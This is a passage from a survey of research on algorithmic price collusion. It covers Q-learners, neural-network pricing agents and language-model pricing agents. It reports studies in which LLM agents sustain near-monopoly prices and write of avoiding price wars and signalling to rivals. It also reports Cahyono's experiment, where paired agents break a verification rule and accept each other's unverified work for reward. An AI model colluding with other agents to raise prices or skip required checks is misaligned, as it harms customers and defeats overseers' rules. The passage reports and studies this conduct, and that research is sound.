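*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* also proves that, in the same class of markets, Q-learners without memory can't keep prices high forever if both sellers explore at a constant but very low rate. As that rate approaches zero, the share of time they spend at the Nash price approaches 100%.

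Part of the reason is that high prices are easier to disrupt than the Nash price. When both sellers charge a high price, one experimental undercut can win the market and start a price war. At the Nash price, a seller that experiments with a higher price sells nothing and lowers it again. Leaving the Nash price takes at least two experiments in quick succession, which is far less likely when experiments are rare.

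Reaching the Nash price can still take an extremely long time, because exploration also makes low prices look better than they are. Suppose costs are zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and both sellers charge 1. Each earns 0.5 per period, which is worth 5 in total. If one seller tries 0.2, it wins the whole market and earns 0.2. The Q-learning formula adds the discounted value of going back to 1, so the estimate for 0.2 moves towards 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. That is a fair value for charging 0.2 once, but charging it forever would be worth at most 2.

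These inflated estimates cause the rebounds that interrupt price wars between memoryless Q-learners. A seller gives up a low price after disappointing profits have lowered its estimate for that price. Each such correction brings the sellers closer to the Nash price, but later experiments can inflate the estimate again.

The paper approximates this process as a random walk. Each experiment moves the sellers one step towards the Nash price with probability p, one step away with probability q, or leaves them where they are. The difference d = p − q is the drift, and r = q/p is the ratio of the two chances. If the sellers start L steps away and can't move any further back, the expected number of experiments until they arrive is

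$$\frac{1}{d}\left(L-\frac{q\,(1-r^L)}{d}\right)$$

when p and q differ, and L(L + 1)/2p when they are equal. Some illustrative values show how much the drift matters:

| Chance of a step forward and back | 20 steps away | 40 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 180 experiments | 380 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 840 | 3,280 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | about 99,500 | about 332 million |

The wait grows roughly in proportion to the distance when the drift is positive, but exponentially when it is negative. A higher discount factor increases the distance and lowers the drift, so patient learners can keep prices high for an extremely long time. In simulations where both sellers explored at random, the drift became negative when the product of the learning rate and the discount factor was large enough. It stayed positive if at least one seller avoided unprofitable experiments.

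Even a positive drift may not help real customers. If a seller sets one price an hour and explores 0.001% of the time, it experiments about once every 11 years, so 180 of these intervals would take about 2,000 years. More frequent exploration would shorten the wait, but the theorem applies only in the limit where exploration is very rare. It also assumes that sellers don't avoid experiments that look bad. Under softmax exploration, which does avoid them, Dolgopolov (2024) found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can survive in the long run.

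### Replacing the table with a neural network

A neural network calculates its estimates from a shared set of parameters. When a seller earns a profit at a price of 1.66, it adjusts these parameters, which also changes its estimates for 1.65 and 1.67 and for similar past prices. With a table, the seller would update only one cell. Generalisation lets the seller learn from fewer experiments, but it also spreads errors. Generalisation can be particularly misleading when products are identical, because profit jumps when a seller undercuts its rival, and a smooth estimate blurs that jump.

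Networks can also lose what they learned earlier. Many train on random samples of stored experience, some of which dates from when the rival behaved differently, so a seller's strategy may keep changing even after its profits look steady.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a tabular Q-learner with two neural-network learners. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each price, as a table does. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of charging each price, in small steps. All three chose from fifteen prices and played against copies of themselves, with these approximate profit gains:

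| Market | Tabular | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test market | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The tabular learners had the highest profits in every market. Their prices varied the most in the test market, but the networks' prices varied more in the other two. Each result comes from 20 runs of a fixed length, with no common test of whether the learners had converged.

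Deng and colleagues also froze trained tabular sellers and let networks learn against them. The networks ended up charging about 1.6, while the tabular sellers stayed near 1.8. At those prices, the demand formula gives the network a profit of 0.363 and the tabular seller 0.218, slightly less than the Nash profit. The tabular sellers didn't punish the networks for undercutting, so any threats they had learned depended on the sellers they had trained with.

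Other experiments contradict the idea that networks compete harder. According to Conjeaud, Hettich (2021) found that deep Q-networks reached results similar to Calvano and colleagues', but faster. Frick found that PPO reached profit gains above 0.80 in the test market within about 5,000 periods, while Deng and colleagues found gains near zero. Frick's PPO sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did. PPO can therefore produce nearly competitive or nearly monopolistic profits, depending on details that neither study isolates.

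Frick's main experiment uses soft actor-critic, which trains one network to estimate the value of prices and another to choose them. The algorithm can explore less when the best price is clear. It also maximises average profit instead of a discounted total, which avoids Q-learning's trouble with discount factors close to 1. After 50,000 periods, profit gains across 100 runs averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two sellers that each treated the other as random would score 0.38, so the average gain alone is weak evidence of collusion.

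Frick therefore forced each seller in turn to switch for one period to its most profitable reply. In 36% of these tests, the seller lost money overall or gained nothing, which counts as passing. The figure had been 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price and a seller could gain little from any change. Passing the test is therefore evidence of collusion only when prices are also high. In the runs that passed at the end, the rival typically punished the price cut for one period, and prices then climbed back gradually. Of the one-period cuts that were unprofitable, 83% were also unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods.

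Learning took 50,000 periods, far fewer than the 850,000 that tabular learners needed on average at the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings. At one price an hour, 50,000 periods is still nearly six years.

Deng and colleagues suggest that training on random samples of past experience prevents collusion because it breaks up the sequence of moves and replies. They didn't test this by removing the sampling. Frick's sellers also train on stored experience, and some of them learned to punish price cuts, so sampling alone isn't enough to prevent collusion.

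### Why the type of regret matters

In a market with identical products, whether high prices can last depends on which kind of regret the sellers keep low. External regret is how much more a seller would have earned by always charging the best single price. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price, where different prices can have different replacements.

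Suppose two sellers have no costs and can charge any whole number from 1 to 10. The cheaper one sells one unit, and equal prices split the sale. Both sellers repeat the prices 10, 4, 4, so each earns 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 over three periods. A seller that always charged 9 instead would also earn 9, all of it in the first period. Always charging 3 would earn 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and any other fixed price would earn less. External regret is therefore zero, although the average price is 6 and in a Nash equilibrium both sellers charge 1 or both charge 2.

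Swap regret measures the earnings the seller missed. A seller that replaced every price of 10 with 9 and every price of 4 with 3 would earn 9 + 3 + 3 = 15.

The same reasoning rules out any price above 2 if both sellers have no swap regret in the long run. Suppose the highest price that either seller keeps charging is above 2. If the rival sometimes matches it, going one step lower would win those sales outright and lose nothing in other periods. If the rival always charges less, the seller earns nothing at this price and would do better charging 1 instead. Either way, the seller has swap regret, so the price can't last. With a small amount of swap regret, high prices can still occur, but only rarely.

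*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) finds that two learners with low external regret can sustain high prices, but that prices fall when both have low swap regret. Prices may stay high if only one seller has low swap regret. For example, if its rival always charged 10, that seller would charge 9.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) suggests that mean-based learners may count as competitive in this kind of market, alongside learners with low swap regret. A mean-based learner rarely chooses a price with a clearly worse record than another. It wouldn't keep following the 10, 4, 4 pattern, because always charging 3 or 9 would have earned more than always charging 10 or 4.

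### Which effects come from the table

Much of the slow learning in the standard experiment comes from storing Q-values in a table. Frick's neural networks learned about 17 times faster, although other parts of the algorithm also changed.

Asker and colleagues' sellers all stored their estimates in the same kind of table, so the gap between 2.13 and 8.34 must come from feedback. A neural network or a human manager that saw only its own sales could also abandon a profitable price after a few bad experiences. Generalising from nearby prices might help it notice the mistake, as the assumption about demand helped Asker and colleagues' sellers.

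Simultaneous experiments would mislead any seller that ignores its rival's price, however it stores its estimates. The Q-learning formula inflates the value of low prices, and deep Q-networks use the same formula. A bandit that tracks only current profits would avoid that inflation, but when both sellers raise prices together, it could still wrongly infer that demand is not very sensitive to price.

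## How language-model agents set prices against each other

Each time a language-model agent sets a price, it reads a text with its instructions, its costs, recent market results and usually some notes it wrote earlier, then writes a reply that includes a price. Unlike a Q-learner, it doesn't need a table of values or a long training period in its market. Researchers have tested these agents in the same kinds of market as Q-learners. Depending on the text, prices have risen close to the monopoly level or fallen to the competitive level, often within a few hundred periods.

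### The parts of a language-model agent

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built an agent that several later experiments copy. Its parts correspond only loosely to those of a Q-learner:

| Part | Tabular Q-learner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | One number for each of 3,375 pairs of situation and price | No number per price, only fixed model weights, a market record and the agent's notes |
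| Learning rate | α, such as 0.15 | No setting; it depends on how far back the record goes and what the agent writes down |
| Exploration | Random picks at a rate ε that fades to zero | Randomness in the model's output, plus any price tests the agent decides to run |
| Discount factor | δ, such as 0.95 | A phrase such as "in the long run" |
| State | The last pair of prices | Up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits, plus the notes |
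| Knowledge at the start | None | Whatever the model learned from its training text, including about price wars |

The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another, usually stay fixed while the agent is in use. A bad week of sales then affects the next price only by changing the text the model is given.

A cell in a Q-table keeps its value until the learner tries that price again in the same situation. Fish and colleagues' agent sees only the last 100 periods, so it loses older results unless it has mentioned them in its notes. These notes matter even without a rival. With a single seller, OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only six of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them after each period.

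The agent also starts with some knowledge of economics. Fish and colleagues asked agents with no market record whether a firm that prices below a competitor typically sells more, and the agents answered yes in all 40 trials. Asker and colleagues had to build a similar assumption into their Q-learners.

### Two GPT-4 agents in the test market

Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' test market for 300 periods. They picked GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitor. They didn't tell either agent the demand formula or whether its competitor was a computer program, and the two agents couldn't exchange messages. In every period, each agent received its instructions, its unit cost, a price ceiling, the record of earlier periods and its own notes. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated its notes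 and set a price.

Fish and colleagues told every agent to make long-run profit its top priority, but they wrote two versions of the rest of the prompt. In the "profit prompt", they told the agent to explore different strategies but added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting prompt", they allowed risky or aggressive tests and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

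Both versions led to prices above the Nash price. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and joint profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues report exact averages for the undercutting prompt and for two later tests:

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 |
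| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.689 | 0.286 | 0.55 |
| The same, with early profit preferred | 1.685 | 0.283 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 0.338 | 1 |

The GPT-5.2 agents, which Fish and colleagues tested in February 2026, charged more than the GPT-4 agents with the undercutting prompt but earned less. Under the demand formula, two sellers that both charged the GPT-5.2 agents' average price of 1.79 in every period would earn 0.325 each, but these agents earned 0.272. The two agents must therefore have charged different prices, or their prices must have varied a good deal between periods or runs. A high average price can hurt customers even when the sellers earn less than they would by both charging that price steadily.

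Language-model agents differ most clearly from the Q-learners in speed. At one price an hour, their 300 periods take 12.5 days, while Calvano and colleagues' learners would need about 97 years. A firm could use a language-model agent without first training it in a simulated market.

### How wording affects prices

The two GPT-4 prompts gave the agents the same goal, and all the agents already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the difference in prices seems to come from what the wording emphasised. Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids are more likely to win.

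The effect of prompt wording carries over to other models better than the high prices do. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the pricing experiment with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but only 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the Nash price, and about 5% of them ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below Nash. The language of the text can also affect the results. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports different outcomes for a two-seller market in English and in Portuguese.

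Threats can keep prices high only if sellers are patient, and an agent's patience is hard to set through a prompt. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the undercutting prompt saying that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", but prices barely changed. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew the agents' attention to the future.

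Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a strong effect when they instead specified the time horizon over which the agent should maximise profit. Pairs of patient agents, based on DeepSeek-R1, charged about 22% more than the Nash price, while short-sighted pairs charged roughly the Nash price. Their instruction was more specific, but they also used a different model, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered. Changing δ from 0.95 to 0.35 in a Q-learner reduces its patience by a known amount, whereas a firm that rewords a prompt has to run the agent to find out how much its patience has changed.

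### What the notes about price wars show

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for the cause of the high prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

To test whether sentences about price wars or undercutting in an agent's plans affect its prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the original runs. They replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and had it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They deleted the other notes in both tests, so the deletion alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite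 directions.

The text in an agent's notes therefore influences its price. But fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned price wars, so those mentions can't directly account for most of the high prices. Fish and colleagues suggest that the profit prompt makes agents avoid price wars even when the agents don't write about them. In support, they point out that the inserted sentence raised prices by only 0.020 for agents with the profit prompt, compared with 0.058 for the others.

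A model's written reasoning is an output, like the prices it sets. It can help predict what the agent will do next, but it doesn't prove why the agent acted. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't. A merchant would learn little from that answer about the prices the agent would set.

The prices themselves also contain some evidence of reward and punishment. Fish and colleagues estimated how much an agent's price depends on the two prices from the period before:

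| Change in an agent's price when | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last price was 1 higher | +0.484 | +0.280 |
| Its rival's last price was 1 higher | +0.103 | +0.022 |

Agents with the profit prompt thus responded more strongly to their rival and took longer to return to their earlier price. But even their average response is too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a single period. It gains 0.028, according to the demand formula. The rival then lowers its price by 0.010, and this reduction shrinks by about half in each later period. If the seller that cut its price returns to 1.80, the rival's response costs it only about 0.011 in total.

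These estimates average over every price change in periods 101 to 300, and an agent might react more harshly to a deep cut. Calvano and colleagues tested this with their Q-learners by forcing price cuts, whereas Fish and colleagues relied on the notes and these averages. An agent that simply copied part of its rival's last price change would also show a positive response to the rival's price. Fish and colleagues show that the agents charge supracompetitive prices, but their evidence that punishment sustains those prices is weaker than the evidence for the Q-learners.

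### A tournament of standard learners

Bichler and colleagues began their 2026 study of language-model agents with a tournament of seven standard learners, which provides a baseline for judging whether language models behave unusually in the same market. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs 0.10 to make, and 1,000 customers buy from the cheaper one at any price up to 0.36. The sellers choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart. Because sellers with equal prices split the customers, the three lowest prices (0.100, 0.113 and 0.126) are all Nash prices.

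Three of the learners (Exp3, UCB and a method that keeps swap regret low) see only their own profits. Another three use the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price. The seventh is the neural-network learner PPO. The tournament included no Q-learner, so it doesn't test Calvano and colleagues' result. Every learner played against every other and against a copy of itself, ten times each, for 10 million periods.

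Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. These included two copies of Exp3, which keeps only external regret low and so could in theory sustain high prices. The exception was PPO against a learner that best-responds to a forecast based on its rival's recent prices, which ended at an average price of 0.219.

UCB ended at competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, but two UCB copies playing each other stayed at about 0.343, near the ceiling. Each earned about 122 per period, and either could have earned about 230 by cutting its price one step, so they weren't in a one-period equilibrium. UCB ignores past prices, so it can't keep the price high by threatening to retaliate against a cut. The price more likely stayed high because identical copies run the same experiments in the same periods.

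Even the pairs that became competitive often took a long time to do so. They settled within 10,000 periods when both learners could evaluate every price, but took a median of about 640,000 when neither could. At one price an hour, 640,000 periods is about 73 years.

### Two interfaces for the same model

Bichler and colleagues then put language-model agents into this market, mostly using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They concentrated on two deployment interfaces.

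The "full-record agent" follows Fish and colleagues' design. Each period, it reads a separate record of each of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and then sets one price. It uses the profit prompt.

Every 25 periods, the "summary agent" gives each of the 21 prices a probability, and ordinary software draws prices from these probabilities until the next decision. This requires far fewer calls to the model, which matters for cheap products. The agent doesn't see its rival's prices. It receives a summary of the last 75 periods that lists how often it used each price and the average sales and profit at that price, along with a trend. It is instructed to choose prices that perform well, without special emphasis on long-run profit.

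When two full-record agents competed, the average market price was 0.322, and the sellers captured 85% of the surplus (the gap between the product's cost and what customers would pay). When two summary agents competed, the price fell to 0.113 and customers kept 95% of the surplus. Another version of the summary agent, which used the profit prompt and made a decision every 50 periods, also ended at 0.113. The profit prompt therefore doesn't lead to high prices under every interface.

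### Language models against other pricing programs

A firm has a reason to adopt a language-model agent if the agent earns more than an ordinary learner. Bichler and colleagues ran the summary agent against Exp3, UCB, PPO and the swap-regret learner, with ten runs of 2,000 periods against each. It earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit in every matchup by charging less than its opponent in most periods. Most of these learners were still testing prices across the whole range in so few periods, and the summary agent quickly found prices below theirs that sold well. Customers also benefited, keeping 72–84% of the surplus near the end of the runs.

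The full-record agent's results come mostly from single runs and depend heavily on the opponent. One opponent was a rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after no sale. From the third period on, the agent charged exactly the same price as the rule. Each tie gave the rule a sale, so the rule raised its price a step, and the agent did the same. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

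The agent adapted quickly, but it missed a better strategy. At the ceiling, each seller earned 130 per period. The agent could have priced one step below the ceiling in one period and matched the rule's new, lower price in the next, which would have brought the rule back to the ceiling. By repeating these two moves, it would have earned 247 and 123.5 in alternate periods, an average of about 185.

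Learners that can calculate what every price would have earned were much harder to beat. One of them, called coin betting, kept its price one or two steps below the full-record agent's high prices and earned 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped setting a high price, and both sellers' prices fell. The forecasting learner from the tournament also earned the larger share of the profit, 54% over 100 periods. The language models' advantage in these tests therefore came mainly from facing slow learners and predictable rules.

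### A formula for the summary agent

Bichler and colleagues tried to reproduce the summary agent's decisions with a simple formula. It numbers the prices from k = 0 (cost) to k = 20 (the ceiling) and gives each a score:

$$S_k=v_k-\beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k-\beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k-m)_+$$

Here $v_k$ is the recent profit at price k, as a share of what one seller would earn by serving everyone at the ceiling. After each period at price k with profit r, it changes to

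$$v_k\leftarrow\lambda r+(1-\lambda)v_k$$

The estimated λ is 0.82, so a single new result counts for 82% of the updated value. λ is this agent's closest counterpart to a learning rate, and it is more than five times the 0.15 in Calvano and colleagues' representative experiment.

The second term subtracts a penalty for prices that recently sold nothing. The failure score $\phi_k$ updates similarly, moving towards 1 after a period without sales and towards 0 after a sale. Its estimated weight, $\beta_{\text{fail}}$, is only 0.018. A price that sells nothing also earns nothing, so the first term already captures most of the failure.

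The third term penalizes price rises. Here m is the price the agent charged most often in the latest block, and $(k-m)_+$ is the number of steps by which k exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. The penalty per step is $\beta_{\text{loc}} = 0.096$.

Suppose the agent has mostly charged price 5 and served the whole market, which gives that price a score of 0.25. Price 6 has sold just as well, so its recent profit is 0.30, but the third term reduces its score to 0.204. Raising the price one step adds only 0.05 to profit when sales stay the same, so the formula never gives a higher score to a higher price that sells equally well.

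Suppose the rival undercuts price 5 once. Recent profit at that price falls from 0.25 to 0.045, and the failure penalty lowers its score to 0.03. If price 4 still has a score of 0.20, it is now far more attractive than price 5. Once the agent mostly charges price 4, the third term also counts against returning to price 5. Two agents that behave this way push each other's prices down.

The formula then turns the scores into probabilities, giving higher scores more weight, and reserves about 18% of the probability for testing the four prices above m. Finally, it mixes the result with the agent's own recent prices, which receive 55–60% of the weight. Bichler and colleagues added this step after seeing that, without it, the formula undercut ordinary learners in 81% of late periods, while the real agent did so in 59%.

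When the finished formula replaced the summary agent in 70 held-out games, its final average price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half price steps. The alternative rules tested were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The formula shows that the summary agent's prices can be closely reproduced without a theory of the rival's intentions, though it doesn't describe what happens inside the model. It also doesn't fit the full-record agent, which often held or restored high prices.

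### What the agent sees

The two interfaces differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues went back to the test market and changed the full-record agent's features separately and together. They ran each version five times:

| Change to the full-record agent | Average price | Notes that discuss the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 98% |
| Gives probabilities instead of one price | 1.94 | 96% |
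| Can't see the rival's price | 1.73 | 45% |
| Reads a summary instead of the full record | 1.71 | 82% |
| Summary, no rival price, and probabilities | 1.59 | 3% |
| The same, with a decision every 50 periods | 1.53 | Not reported |

Replacing a single price with probabilities made almost no difference, but each of the two changes to the information cut the average price by roughly 0.2, and the two together cut it further. The effect of hiding the rival's price varied across the five runs, some of which stayed close to the monopoly price. No version reached the Nash price of 1.473.

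Agents that chose from a list of prices and saw only the last five periods still charged about the monopoly price, so shortening the record didn't have the same effect as summarizing it. A five-period record shows who moved first and how the other seller replied. The summary groups results by price and loses most of that order, so the agent can't easily see that its rival responded to a price cut. Q-learners with no memory of past prices are in a similar position, and they also ended close to the competitive price in Calvano and colleagues' experiments.

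In the winner-takes-all market, the full-record agents wrote about the rival in 94% of their notes, using phrases about price wars, retaliation or keeping prices high. The summary agents wrote about the rival in 34% of their notes and about which of their own prices had worked or failed in 98%. Bichler and colleagues counted these topics by searching for keywords, and they treat the notes as behaviour rather than as a record of the model's hidden computation. An agent that has never seen its rival's price has less reason to write about the rival, so a lack of such notes is poor evidence of harmless intentions.

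### High prices that one seller restores and another undercuts

Bichler and colleagues also paired agents with different interfaces in the winner-takes-all market, matching a full-record agent with a summary agent that decided every period. Prices didn't simply end up between the two self-play results. Each version is a single run of 300 periods.

In one run, both agents could see each other's prices. After about 45 unstable periods, both moved to the top of the price range. In the last 100 periods, the full-record agent always charged the ceiling price of 0.36. The summary agent earned 66% of the profit by matching that price in two thirds of those periods and going one step lower in the rest. Prices were almost at the monopoly level, but this part of the run doesn't meet the economic definition of collusion because the full-record agent never punished the price cuts. The summary agent could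 have earned more by undercutting every time.

In the other run, the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price. It learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable while the full-record agent stayed near the ceiling, and it raised its price to just below that. The full-record agent lost most of its customers, briefly undercut its rival to win them back, and then returned to a high price. This pattern repeated, and the market price averaged 0.26. Bichler and colleagues call it "anchor-and-harvest", where one seller keeps its price high (the anchor) and another prices just below it and takes most of the sales. The summary agent earned 71% of the profit, although it had less information.

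The agent with the full record sometimes undercuts the one with the summary. When the summary agent set a single price instead of probabilities, it earned 86% of the profit if it could see its rival's price and 25% if it couldn't. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra replaced Gemini and answered without a reasoning stage, the two agents split the profit equally at the price ceiling. With reasoning on, the full-record agent earned 96% of the profit.

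The number of sellers had no consistent effect either. Three full-record agents repeatedly undercut high prices and then restored them, with a market price of 0.26 near the end. Four such agents failed to keep prices high at first, but all four charged the ceiling price from period 74. Keppo and colleagues' patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price when there were three of them, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. The run with four full-record agents shows that having more sellers doesn't guarantee competition, but we can't estimate from one run how often this would happen.

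### Which kinds of instability return

Language-model agents also face the moving-target problem. An agent's record shows how its rival behaved before the rival read the latest results, so a price based on that record may no longer suit the rival's current behavior. The summary agent adapts quickly to such changes because it relies mostly on recent results. This helps it against slow learners, but it also means that a single lost sale can start a round of price cuts.

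Price cycles also occur with language-model agents, but for a different reason than in Klein's market, where the same seller always reset the price because the Q-learners couldn't randomise. In the anchor-and-harvest run with the hidden rival price, the full-record agent was also the one that restored the high price, and it earned less. But its output is partly random, so its design didn't force it to keep doing this. In its notes, the agent often describes a high price as a signal to the rival or a way to reset the market. This fits its behaviour, but nobody has tested whether the notes cause the resets.

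Language-model agents can also stop changing their prices, even though no schedule reduces their exploration. In the test market, the unmodified full-record agents repeated their previous price in 92% of their last 50 decisions, compared with only 2% for the agents with the lowest prices. A Q-learner settles partly because its schedule ends its experiments, whereas a full-record agent can settle because it keeps seeing the same profitable price in its record and is warned in its prompt against harming profits.

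This kind of stability depends on a record that becomes less informative over time. By period 174, the four sellers that reached the ceiling in period 74 had only ceiling prices in their 100-period records. They could know what happened at lower prices only from their notes or the model's general knowledge. The model's output is still partly random, so an agent could later try a lower price, and the others would then have to respond to something missing from their records.

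Q-learning can overestimate the value of low prices, a problem with no obvious counterpart in language-model agents. The summary agent can't make that mistake because its formula contains only current profits. It is harder to say whether the full-record agent can, since it has no comparable formula.

The experiments are also too short to establish convergence in the sense used for Q-learners. Calvano and colleagues require 100,000 periods without a change, which would take 200,000 calls to the model for two sellers that reprice every period. Bichler and colleagues caution that even when a high price is steady, a seller may be able to earn more by changing its strategy. Testing this would require letting one agent change its whole strategy while its rivals kept responding as before.

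Finally, the model's weights change when the provider retrains it. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a theoretical market where both sellers use the same model and retraining changes its tendency to recommend high prices. If the model's output follows that tendency only loosely, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Above a critical level of consistency, the market has two stable outcomes, one of them collusive. Firms that configure an agent to be reliable and reproducible can therefore also make collusion possible.

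## Rivals that differ, are replaced or exchange messages

In most pricing simulations, the sellers run the same program, learn together from the start and can't contact each other. Real sellers buy software from different vendors, replace it at different times and may be able to message each other. Changing any of these conditions can bring high prices down, but in some experiments prices stayed just as high or rose further.

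### Q-learners that meet a new rival

A trained Q-learner's strategy is a list of replies that worked against one particular rival. Calvano and colleagues' learners lost most of their extra profit when they faced new rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained 250 pairs of learners at each of eight cost levels, in a version of the test market with 20 prices. The pairs reached average profit gains of 0.70 to 0.87. The researchers then matched learners from different pairs and switched off learning and exploration. Average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the sellers continued.

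Almost all the trained pairs had learned some way of punishing a price cut and returning to high prices, but the details varied from pair to pair. In the two-price market, for example, two win-stay-lose-shift sellers could charge 1.925 forever, and so could two grim-trigger sellers. But if a seller from the first pair is matched with one from the second, and they didn't both charge the high price last period, the grim-trigger seller charges the low price from then on. The win-stay-lose-shift seller returns to the high price whenever the two prices were equal in the previous period, so it alternates between high and low. It earns 0.170 per period on average and its rival earns 0.295, for a profit gain of only 0.09.

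Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting, a machine-learning term for learning the peculiarities of the training data instead of something more general. Even among the original partners, some pairs had several resting points, and a disturbance could leave them stuck at a lower price than before.

Rivals with different costs also reduced the profit gain, by 72% on average. The learners could restore high profits if they kept updating their tables, even without exploring, but this again took a very long time. The original training had taken over two million periods on average, or more than 200 years at one price an hour.

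High prices did survive a change of rival when the learners could see only their own last price. In the markets with higher costs, these learners still earned high profits, which were almost the same against new rivals as against the rivals they had trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that firms could make collusion robust by agreeing on how to design their software. But a seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish a cut, so the rival could always gain by switching to its best one-period reply. Prices stayed high because neither learner had found that reply, and a firm with a better learner could exploit this mistake.

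### Replacing one of two language-model agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested the effect of replacing agents, using language models. In the main experiment, two agents work on a joint task instead of setting prices. Each checks a piece of code for bugs, and they exchange short messages about their evidence and accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete work log. Each log has at least 2,000 characters, but a message can have at most 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, agents earn points for correct verdicts, and accepting is usually correct. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept.

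For each of three models, Cahyono saved the records of 15 pairs once both agents had accepted in two episodes. The pairs then continued from those records, with one change at a time:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
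| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Deleting an agent's whole memory always ended the behaviour, but deleting one part often didn't. Which part mattered most depended on the model.

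Cahyono replaced an agent by deleting only its memory. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. In 13 of 15 Gemini runs, the pair had accepted each other's work twice within five episodes, compared with four of 15 runs with two new agents. For GPT-6-Luna, this happened in 15 of 30 runs with an experienced agent and two of 15 with two new agents. DeepSeek pairs always reached this point, with or without an experienced agent.

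A Q-learner stores replies to particular prices, and those replies may not make sense with another rival. The language-model agents' records instead contained a general belief that a summary is enough evidence, which they could apply to any partner. The incentives also differ, because accepting a partner's work usually earns points whatever the partner does, while a seller that keeps charging 1.925 when a new rival charges 1.473 earns 0.1180 instead of the 0.3375 it would earn if both charged 1.925. An agent that keeps accepting work from strangers might therefore still lower its price when a stranger undercuts it.

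Cahyono also ran a small pilot in the test market, using GPT-6-Luna and the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues. In three of five markets, both sellers' prices reached a band around the monopoly price. When these three markets ran for another ten periods each, both sellers stayed in the band in all 30 periods if neither was replaced, in nine of the 30 if one was, and in one if both were. Replacing sellers didn't benefit customers, because the new sellers opened near the price ceiling, well above the monopoly price. The pilot therefore can't show whether an experienced agent would keep prices high next to a newcomer that starts out competing.

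### Sellers with different goals or information

Keppo and colleagues left the sellers in place and made them different from each other. They started with two identical, patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and changed one of them, with ten runs for each pairing:

| Pairing | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 1.801 | 22% |
| One agent uses a smaller model | 1.775 | 21% |
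| One agent cares only about current profit | 1.619 | 10% |
| One agent can't see its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% |
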